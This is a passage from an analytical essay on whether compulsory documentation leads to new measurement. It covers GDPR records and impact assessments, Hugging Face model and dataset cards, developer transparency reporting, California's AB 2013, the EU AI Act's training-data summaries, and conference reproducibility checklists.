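In July 2025, the privacy campaign group noyb, which files legal complaints against companies, surveyed data-protection professionals. Noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) reports that 82% of those working for controllers thought risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. Respondents also rated impact assessments as a lot of work for limited protection. An assessment with a predetermined conclusion is unlikely to include a test that could contradict it. However, noyb recruited respondents through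 its newsletter and social media, and its followers may be more critical than the profession as a whole.

Individual cases show problems with timing as well as quality. The British government launched its COVID-19 Test and Trace programme in May 2020 without completing an impact assessment, which it conceded that July after the Open Rights Group threatened legal action. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, assessed its chatbot My AI before offering it to all its British users in 2023. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found the assessment inadequate, particularly on the risks to children, but accepted a revised version in 2024, more than a year after the launch.

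An impact assessment can also be completed without checking whether the software is biased. Before using live facial recognition, South Wales Police wrote one under a British provision for police forces that closely resembles Article 35. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the assessment did not properly assess the risks to people's rights. Separately, the court found that the force had breached equality law, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups, because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

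The best counterexample is *DPIA Diagnostic Data in Microsoft Office ProPlus* (2018), an assessment that the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned from the consultancy Privacy Company. Government employees used Microsoft Office on about 300,000 computers. The consultants examined the data that the software sent to Microsoft and questioned the company about it. They learned that Microsoft was collecting up to 25,000 types of event from Office programs, and they identified eight high risks to users' privacy. Microsoft later changed both the software and its contract with the Dutch government.

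The impact assessment prompted new measurement of a technical system. But unlike a developer assessing its own model, the ministry was a very large customer examining someone else's product, so it had little reason to want a reassuring answer and enough bargaining power to get changes. The government had also been using Office for years before the assessment, although Article 35 calls for it beforehand.

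### What regulators and surveys found

Regulators have occasionally checked Article 30 records. Ireland's Data Protection Commission examined a group of them in late 2022 and, according to the law firm MHC, found that most of the organisations had failed to maintain appropriate records. The regulator's own 2023 guidance gives no such count. It advises organisations to break the record down by business function and to make it understandable without other documents, which suggests that some of the records it examined were too general to be very useful.

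In 2018, the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, a group of regulators, collected answers from 356 organisations in 18 countries about how they managed privacy. Nearly three quarters had put a person or team in charge of compliance, but around a quarter had no programme of self-assessments or internal audits. The sample extended beyond the EU and the organisations reported on themselves, so the true share without such a programme may be larger.

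*GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* (noyb, 2024) reports an earlier survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, about 74% of whom said that a regulator who walked into an average company would find "relevant violations". These answers are guesses about other people's companies and cover the whole GDPR, so they can't establish how many records are missing or false.

The 2025 survey asked about Article 30. Of the 1,190 responses, noyb analysed 510, excluding people who had skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies were not covered by the GDPR. Most of the 510 worked in organisations with at least 500 employees. Respondents reported spending a lot of time on the records. They were split on whether the records protect people, with slightly more saying they do.

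Among respondents in companies with fewer than 250 employees, 43% said they spent more than a fifth of their time on the records. That figure is probably too high, because respondents' estimates for all their tasks added up to more than a working week. From this figure, noyb infers that many small companies keep records without being obliged to. This is doubtful, because the GDPR's exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees doesn't cover processing that is risky, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health information. Paying staff every month is more than occasional, so nearly every employer has to record something.

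None of these sweeps or surveys recorded what organisations knew about their data before they had to write it down, so they give some idea of how good the paperwork is but don't show how many companies discovered anything while producing it.

### Paperwork or deletion

Waldman, whose interviews pointed to symbolic compliance with privacy law, would expect few discoveries. The law uses many vague words, such as "appropriate", and companies let their compliance staff, and increasingly vendors of compliance software, decide what those words require. Both groups tend to treat the law as a source of legal risk to the company rather than as protection for its customers. They therefore produce policies, completed templates and records that would help in an investigation.

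Waldman's complaint is largely that companies substitute documents for the protection the law intends. Article 30 is an unusual case because the law itself requires the document. Its wording is also fairly specific, which leaves compliance staff less room to reinterpret it. The greater danger is that a company will write an accurate record and never use it, rather than that it will invent a merely symbolic form of compliance.

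Other interviews gave a more hopeful picture of privacy staff. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found that privacy staff were most involved in business decisions in the United States and Germany, and attributed this to broad legal duties combined with pressure from regulators and the public. In France and Spain, where companies focused on formal obligations such as registering their databases, privacy work was more often a narrow legal task. But the interviews predate the GDPR, and were mainly with senior privacy officers, who may overestimate their influence on engineers.

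Defenders of the inventory reply that companies which had to list their data found some they did not need, and deleted it. *Wired* reported in 2017 that the British pub chain Wetherspoons had erased its entire customer email database because it considered the data not worth the risk of holding. This was the year before the GDPR took effect, but the company had also suffered a data breach in 2015, and it would have known about its mailing list without an inventory. Cisco, which sells security products, surveyed more than 3,000 security professionals for its *Data Privacy Benchmark Study* (2019). About two in five said that their privacy spending had made operations more efficient because their data was now organised and catalogued. This supports the claim that inventories are useful, but does not show that companies made them because of the law.

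The strongest quantitative evidence comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024), which compares EU companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. It uses records from a large cloud-computing provider, so it doesn't rely on the companies' own reports. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

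Inventories may have contributed to the drop in stored data, but so may other parts of the GDPR. The law limits how long organisations can keep data, tightens the rules on consent and sets larger fines for breaking these rules than for failing to keep records. Any of these could lead a company to store less. Demirer and colleagues measured the volume of data in storage, so they could not tell whether companies had deleted old data or collected less new data.

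No study appears to have isolated the effect of Article 30 from that of the rest of the GDPR. All the main duties took effect on the same day, and the exemption for companies with fewer than 250 employees is too narrow to make them a proper comparison group. It is plausible that record-keeping led companies to discover data they had lost track of, and that it produced unused files, as Waldman claims, but nobody has measured how common either outcome is.

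### Exempting more companies

EU lawmakers are about to narrow the requirement. On May 21, 2025, the European Commission proposed COM(2025) 501, a bill that would relieve more companies of several administrative duties. *EU small mid-cap companies to see GDPR record-keeping obligations eased* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reported that organisations with fewer than 750 employees would no longer need the Article 30 record for low-risk processing. The Commission wanted to soften a "cliff-edge" at 250 employees, where companies lose the concessions for small businesses and compliance duties rise sharply. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, the Commission put the number of companies in its new middle category at nearly 38,000. The record-keeping change would affect many more companies, because it also widens the narrow exemption for smaller firms.

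*Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (EDPB, 2025) reports that the EU's data-protection authorities supported the idea but asked for clarifications. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states then raised the limit to 1,000 employees. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), keeps the duty for processing that is likely to pose a high risk, and a company with some high-risk activities has to record only those. Public authorities get no exemption. Companies whose core business involves regular, large-scale monitoring of people, or large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, must also continue to record that processing.

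Parliament approved the package in late November 2026. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reports that each of its four laws received between 572 and 627 votes in favour. The Commission estimates that the whole package will save businesses €380 million a year, but most of the package is unrelated to data protection. As of November 27, the Council still had to formally adopt the changes, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

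Under the new rule, the travel company could stop recording its ordinary newsletter list, but it would still need an entry for the model if it judged the training likely to pose a high risk. The company makes this judgement itself, and to do so properly it needs to know what data it holds, which is the purpose of the inventory. If it decides that the risk is low, a regulator will have no entry to check. The survey found that risk assessments usually reach a predefined outcome, which gives some reason to worry about letting companies judge their own risk. Headcount is also a poor guide to how much data a company handles, and respondents to noyb preferred a threshold based on the number of people affected.

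According to noyb, the exemption will have little effect because small companies keep records anyway. noyb bases that prediction on the doubtful inference from the 43% figure, but it may still be right, since companies will need much of the same information to answer customers' requests for their data.

The change could let researchers study Article 30 separately. They could compare companies just below 1,000 employees with companies just above that size, before and after the exemption, to see whether the smaller ones become worse at finding a customer's data on request. The agreed text calls for the Commission to report within five years on the changes, including their effect on administrative burden and competitiveness, but does not specifically mention whether companies lose track of personal data.

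## Model cards and datasheets, first voluntary and then partly compulsory

An Article 30 record stays in a company's files unless a regulator asks for it. AI researchers designed model cards and datasheets for publication, and for years no law required anyone to write one. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report a model's performance separately for different groups, for example by age, sex or skin type. A developer that had only calculated overall accuracy would need a new analysis to complete the card. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru and colleagues proposed a list of questions for a dataset's makers. The makers can answer most of them from memory, but one asks how the people in the data are distributed by characteristics such as age and gender, which may require a count.

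Both forms therefore had some fields that called for measurement. Developers were at first free to leave those fields blank, and how they treated them then is a baseline for judging the later laws.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, encourages developers to attach a card to each one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each developer had filled in.

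| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers can fill in the training section from memory but need to run a test to fill in the evaluation section. That may explain much of the gap between the two, but developers also left out citations, which require no testing.

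Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in model cards' filled-in evaluation sections by theme and found that 26.9% of the sections presented results. Since 15.4% of cards had such a section, about 4% of all cards presented results there. The true share is probably higher, because a method that sorts sentences can miss numbers in tables. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

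Much of the text in the limitations sections required no testing. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production use. Other developers inferred limitations from the model they had built on. One who had used BERT, an early Google language model, warned that the new model "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". The warning was sensible, but the developer could write it without checking for bias.

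The share of cards with an evaluation or limitations section was falling over time, while the share with an environmental section was rising. The rise was due to AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card, including an estimate of the carbon emissions. They produced 542 of the 639 environmental sections. Most of those estimates would presumably not exist without the tools, so they are close to new measurement in the sense used here, except that no rule prompted them. Only 97 environmental sections came from cards made without the tools, so building the measurement into the software produced far more of them than just including a heading on the form.

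Liang and colleagues also ran a trial on 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, averaging almost 600 words. To remove any trend that affected all the models, the team compared the change in downloads between the three weeks before and after with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately by comparison.

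This gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, but it is not evidence about testing. The cards took an average of 40 minutes each to write, which is enough time to gather what is already known about a model but hardly enough to evaluate it. The trial shows how much better a card can look when someone only repackages existing information.

Datasets show a similar pattern. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examines 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The cards mostly described the dataset and its structure. The section on considerations for using the data, which includes topics such as social impact and bias, had the least text. Popularity may encourage people to write better cards, or well-resourced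 teams may produce both popular datasets and good cards.

### What developers report when they release a model

Companies that build large models have more staff than the typical Hugging Face user, and more people read their documents, but their reports still have large gaps. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports, and the scores rose in the quarter when the AI Act's testing duty took effect. They also scored 248 sources that appeared after the models' release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 were developers' comparisons of their own models with other companies'. On the scale from 0 to 3, a vague statement such as "We check for X" earned 1, and a concrete result with little explanation of the method earned 2. Developers' reporting on their own models averaged 0.77, while third parties' reporting averaged 2.64.

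The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A release report scored zero on every topic it left out, whereas an outside study entered the dataset only if it had evaluated something relevant. Release reports alone averaged about 0.56, and they left 873 of 1,302 topic entries blank. On the topics they did address, they averaged about 1.7. Third parties still gave more detail, but by this measure the gap is closer to one point than two.

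| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

The third column counts results for individual models, so one study can contribute many. Anyone with access to a model can test it for hate speech, which helps explain the count of 1,388. A disclosure rule can add the most on topics where the developer is the only possible source, such as what it paid its data labellers, even if the rule produces no new measurement.

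Reporting also became thinner over time, both because new companies published little and because established ones began to report less. Meta gave detailed bias results for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and stayed below 1 in every quarter from the start of 2023. Bias reporting fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It recovered to 1.09 the next quarter, though from half as many models.

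### What a blank field can mean

These declines in reporting do not necessarily mean that developers tested less. The scoring guide had an instruction for cases where a developer stated that it had not run an evaluation, but the annotators never used it because no developer stated this in a report.

The interviews suggest that the reasons for blank fields vary by topic. One person at a for-profit company said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". This person was describing companies that withhold information, and a company that pays for its own electricity has at least the raw figures. Environmental information about Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Large model appeared between about six months and a year and a half after their release. Other developers lack the information. One interviewee complained that some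 companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes a model's environmental impact harder to calculate.

A university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it. An evaluator at a company called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming". Blank fields on bias are therefore more likely to mean that nobody ran a good test. If that is right, and a law required both environmental and bias figures, companies could take the environmental figures largely from records they already had, but some would have to develop a test for bias.

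The researchers found the ten interviewees through their own contacts. Five were from for-profit companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. Interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The remark that companies run some tests because "regulation forces us" has some support from another company interviewee, who discussed "regulatory requirements and compliance" as a motive for running evaluations.

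But companies also evaluate some topics without being forced by regulation. Sensitive content had the fewest blanks of the seven topics, and the same person who spoke of being forced by regulation said that it "gets very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. A university researcher said this is because companies worry about their reputation, which a toxic answer threatens more obviously than unequal performance does. Testing requirements would probably have the least effect on topics where a bad result already embarrasses the company, and the most on topics that customers rarely ask about.

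### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers can also press developers to disclose more by ranking them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team started in 2023, scores large AI companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. For the 2024 edition, companies submitted their own reports and published new information on an average of 16.6 items. They already knew much of this information, such as how much computing power they had used or whether they had employed people to create training data.

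The average score then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covered 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was still about four points above the first edition's, according to Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The drop of about 17 points can't be attributed to growing secrecy alone, because the test, the companies and the way the team gathered information all changed. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Some items became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing several capabilities in general terms, but now had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. Four of the 13 companies were newcomers, and three of them scored well below average. Only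 seven companies submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before, so the team had to search for public information on the other six. Submitting a report helps a company's score because the company can use it to disclose information for the first time.

Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained among the top three. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by two to six. The same new list applied to all five, so its greater difficulty can't easily explain why Meta and Mistral fell so much further. Mistral had stopped submitting a report, while Meta still submitted one.

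The individual items distinguish measurement from paperwork better than the total does. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what the model could do, which also serve as advertising. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Eight described the safety measures they had added in training, but only three published tests of how well those measures worked. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Overlap inflates scores because the model has been trained on the answers, and a developer has to search its own training data to measure it.

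The Index lets companies admit what they don't know. If a developer rents its computers and can't get energy figures, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has them. This is similar to the "explain why not" wording in medical checklists, and it is less ambiguous than a blank.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. The timing almost entirely rules out the Code as the cause. The companies chose which model to submit in May 2025 and prepared their reports in May and June, but the Commission didn't publish the Code until July 10. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had no influence on how much the companies disclosed, though they noticed that Google's latest safety framework covered harmful manipulation, a risk named in the Code.

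The gap also depends on very few companies, with eight signatories, including xAI, which signed only one chapter, and five non-signatories. Excluding IBM shrinks the signatories' lead to about four points, while excluding AI21 Labs, which did not sign but scored 66, widens it to about 19. Companies that already publish a lot may also find it easier to sign. A better comparison would score the same companies on the same items before and after the Code, to see whether the signatories' scores rose more.

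### California's compulsory datasheet

Lawmakers have since made parts of these documents compulsory. Some rules for medical AI require a kind of model card, and California and the EU now require AI developers to publish something close to a datasheet. California enacted its law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024 and gave developers until January 1, 2026 to publish information about their training data, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. Developers must do so again for each later release. Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

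Lawmakers softened the bill as it moved through the legislature, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. A state Assembly committee wanted Californians to know what they were buying, and others hoped disclosure would reduce bias or protect workers whom employers assess with AI. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets. Lawmakers then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. The final text covers data used to train, test, validate or fine-tune a model. Developers must give the data's general sources and characteristics and explain how it serves the system's purpose, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They must also say whether it includes personal information or copyrighted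 material.

The legislature's judiciary committee mentioned bias as a reason for the bill, but a developer can comply without testing its data or checking whether it underrepresents anyone. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the text also contains no specific penalty or means of enforcement.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted documents by the deadline. OpenAI's is short, but the law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), found that it touches on each of the 12 required categories. Its listed data sources include "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access" and information from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed and includes some information on how the company acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of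 the documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

The law probably led to little or no new measurement at these companies. The passages that Shen and colleagues quote from OpenAI and Google contain no figures. Where the law requires a number, it accepts a range, and developers have to know roughly how much data they use in order to plan the computation. Finding out how much of the data is personal or copyrighted would take a real search, but the law only requires developers to disclose whether any of it is. Google states that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", which it could have written without examining the data.

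Anthropic's longer document might contain something its staff had to look up or count. But a company already has most of the facts about where its data came from and how engineers processed it, and an outsider can't see when it compiled them.

Other developers may copy OpenAI's shorter summary. Goodwin observed that many had been waiting to see what the leading companies would publish and would probably base their own documents on it. Edelman described a similar process in employment law, in which organisations facing a vague duty settle among themselves what counts as compliance. If the short summary becomes the standard, a smaller company that had planned a careful inventory has less reason to carry it out.

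xAI chose to sue. Its complaint, filed shortly before the law took effect, argues that AB 2013 compels speech and takes trade secrets without giving consumers anything they can use. The case has since gone to an appeals court, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected a ruling later in 2026. The complaint is somewhat at odds with the documents that other companies published. If a few general paragraphs are enough to comply, the law can hardly reveal many secrets, though a court might read it as demanding more.

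Even a detailed summary would be hard to check, because a model can learn from a document without repeating it. Failing to extract a text from the model therefore does not prove that the developer left it out of the training data. Shen and colleagues think investigations may have to start with complaints from data suppliers, workers or consumers who know a summary is wrong, so a developer that guesses at an answer runs little risk of being found out.

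### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act's version applies to all general-purpose models on the EU market, including free ones. Article 53 requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Office released the six-page template on July 24, 2025, nine days before the duty took effect for new models. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Office was to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, so providers could not be fined for noncompliance during the first year.

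Most large developers appear to have used that year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. A Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported the same absence and said that some companies had offered a paragraph or two on training data in other documents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published something for California, which has a similar law with no stated penalty. The EU's template requires more information, which may be why they had not published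 summaries there.

The researchers did find four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also included a Microsoft file about its Phi-4 model that closely resembled the template, though Microsoft didn't present it as the required summary. They scored each document on 242 points, grouped under transparency (how clear and complete it was) and usefulness to people who might want to enforce their rights.

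| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The four labelled summaries look like good-faith efforts. Their faults were mostly small. For example, Hugging Face's section on synthetic data was missing a field, and SpeakLeash tended to refer readers to other papers for details. Microsoft's file was sparse and left out the section on user data. Microsoft answered one question about training data with the boilerplate statement that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

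High scores do not mean that the developers measured anything new. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative emphasize openness and had already published a great deal about their training data, so they largely used the template to reorganize existing information. Bria trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires relatively little information. Blankvoort and colleagues excluded questions that did not apply from the score, so a company with simple data sources can score very well while disclosing few facts. The researchers also had no access to the training data, which limited how far they could check whether the answers were true.

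Developers can mostly fill in the template with what they already know. It offers three bands for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text), so no one needs a new count to choose between them. The section on data that the provider collected from the web is more demanding, because it requires a list of the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each, with a shorter list for small companies.

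Of everything the two laws require, that list is the most likely to make developers measure something new. To produce it, a developer has to total its collected text, images and other material by website and rank the results. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative largely avoided this task because they trained mainly on datasets that others had already assembled. OpenAI and Google run their own web crawlers and would have to do it. Their systems may already record the totals, but the companies had little reason to rank them before the template existed.

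## Compulsory checklists at AI research conferences

Leading AI conferences usually require researchers to complete a checklist about each paper they submit, whereas people who upload a model to Hugging Face can leave its card blank. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began requiring a checklist in 2019. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023. Knowing these dates lets researchers compare papers from before and after the requirement. Many of the people who complete the checklists also work for companies that develop AI. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Google and Microsoft had more papers on large general-purpose models than any other institution at the eight conferences it examined.

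The NeurIPS checklist is meant to help other researchers repeat an experiment. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 version, which listed 17 things that a paper might include. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to each, first when they submitted the paper and again with the final version. According to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), authors must now justify each answer in a sentence or two, and NeurIPS rejects any paper that lacks a checklist without reviewing it.

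Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, adopted a similar form in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, stress that authors had to say whether their paper included each piece of information, but did not have to include it. They could answer "no" and still submit the paper, though reviewers could see the answer.

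### Recall and fresh runs

Authors can answer most checklist items from memory or from their files, including where the data came from, how they split it between training and testing, and which hyperparameters they used. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the speed of learning, that researchers choose before training, often by trying many combinations.

Error bars may take more work. Training involves random choices controlled by a number called the seed, so the same model trained with five different seeds will usually get five different scores. Error bars can show how much those scores vary. A researcher who trained the model only once would have to train it again to measure that variation, although NeurIPS also accepts error bars calculated by resampling existing results.

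NeurIPS asks for the hardware, the computing needed for each run and an estimate of the total, according to the guidelines reprinted in *ScAn-Bench* (2026). It also asks whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for instance on failed experiments. Authors whose systems kept logs can look this up, but others have to repeat a run or guess. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), one team answered "no" to the question about computing resources because its cluster "did not log computational resources". The team estimated that the experiments would take less than 24 hours on a modern GPU, the type of chip commonly used to train AI models.

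Papers sometimes omit error bars even when their experiments were repeated. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answered "no" to the checklist question on error bars, although it published averages over three training seeds and so already had the results needed to calculate a simple measure of spread. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), by contrast, explained that it lacked the resources to repeat full training runs.

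The original NLP checklist came from Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, who wrote that their work was about reporting, "not about running additional experiments". Their most technical item asks for the expected score of the best model after n attempts at choosing hyperparameters. If a researcher has tried random settings, the estimate is

E[best of n] = Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F₋(v)ⁿ],

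where the sum runs over the different scores v, F(v) is the share of attempts that scored v or less, and F₋(v) is the share that scored strictly less. Suppose four attempts scored 60, 70, 80 and 90. The expected score is 75 for a single attempt and 81.25 for the best of two. Readers learn how much of a good result came from repeated tries, but the researcher has not trained another model. The number is new, though it comes entirely from runs that the researcher had already done.

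### Before and after

Pineau and colleagues report that fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS also introduced a policy in 2019 saying it expected code, so the checklist may not be the reason for the increase. ICML reached 67% that year by encouraging authors to submit code, before it had a compulsory checklist. Even if a checklist does lead more researchers to publish their code, they can do so without running any new tests.

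The error-bar answers were less encouraging. Authors said error bars were not applicable for 36% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2019. Only about a tenth of submissions seem to have had no experiments, so roughly a quarter were experimental papers whose authors thought the question did not apply. There is no comparable figure for 2018.

Dodge and colleagues provided an earlier baseline for NLP by checking which checklist items appeared in 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference in the field. Magnusson and colleagues then analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

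| Item | What the author needs | 2018 papers, checked by hand | 2020–21 submissions, authors' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the data | Recall | 92% | Over half |
| Best hyperparameters | Recall | 74% | Over half |
| Link to code | Existing files | 30% | 46% |
| Score on validation data | Usually an existing result | 24% | Over half |
| Computing infrastructure | Recall | 18% | Over half |
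| Running time | A log, or a fresh run | 14% | Under half |
| Method of choosing hyperparameters | Recall | 14% | Over half |
| Spread of results | Several existing runs, or fresh ones | 10% | Under half |
| Number of hyperparameter trials | Recall | 10% | Under half |
| Range of hyperparameters tried | Recall | 8% | Over half |

Reporting appears to have increased for eight of the ten items. Reporting of hyperparameter ranges, which an author can copy from a configuration file, rose from 8% to over half. Reporting of the spread of results started at a similar level but stayed under half. This fits the idea that authors more readily supply what they already have, but reporting of the number of trials, which an author only has to remember, also stayed under half. Magnusson and colleagues also noticed a group of papers that tended to report running time and hardware but not the spread of results.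 They suggest these experiments may have been too expensive to repeat.

However, the two columns are measured differently, and authors may overstate what their papers contain. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' statements that they had provided code. Applying a similar discount, Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true rate in NLP might be about 33%, just above the 30% in 2018. The discount is rough because reviewers can overlook a link, and a sample of 50 papers has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Still, most of the apparent increase in code sharing could come from the switch to self-reporting.

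Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2020, EMNLP asked for the expected score described above, or for the mean and variance at different numbers of trials. In 2021, it accepted any summary statistic, such as a mean or an error bar. The share of authors answering "yes" differed by 27 percentage points between the two years, while answers to most other items hardly changed. Researchers are unlikely to have changed how they ran experiments that much in a year, so the easier question probably explains nearly all of the difference.

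Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024, so they didn't have to rely on self-reporting. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, but much of that increase came before the checklists. The researchers tracked seven items at each conference and tested whether each one rose faster after the conference introduced its checklist or, in ICLR's case, an optional statement. This happened in 15 of the 35 combinations of item and conference, no more than would be expected by chance.

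This comparison could miss a real effect. A one-off jump in the first year might not make the later trend steeper, and an item that most papers already include cannot become much more common. NeurIPS, which had the earliest checklist, also did better than the others, with faster growth in five of its seven items. But a result at least that good would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

The exception was the reporting of hardware, which rose faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, its growth increased from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. This is the best evidence in the study that a checklist changed what authors wrote, but naming the hardware requires no measurement. None of the seven items covers error bars or repeated seeds, so the study cannot show whether authors ran more experiments.

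### What authors knew but left out

The amount of information that researchers had but did not publish is usually unknown, but Hao and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Respondents could give the number of GPUs for 288 of the papers, but readers found it in only 172. A rule requiring this number would therefore mostly lead researchers to report information they already have rather than measure something new.

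The published numbers were often incomplete as well. The researchers could compare 140 papers with their authors' answers. In 46% of cases, the author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed, and in 15%, fewer. Respondents said they had left out some experiments or described only the setup that ran most of them. The answers rely on memory, but they suggest that the NeurIPS question about unreported computing addresses a real gap in reporting.

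Papers gave GPU details more often at conferences whose checklists asked for them, though those conferences may differ in other ways. Many NLP papers still omit this information. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that 49.6% of 13,921 papers named a GPU model and 38.5% also gave the number of GPUs.

### Checking the answers

In the 2020–21 NLP data, 664 submissions, or about 6%, had "yes" for every checklist item. Conferences accepted these papers less often than average, although papers with more "yes" answers generally had higher acceptance rates. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get past the form.

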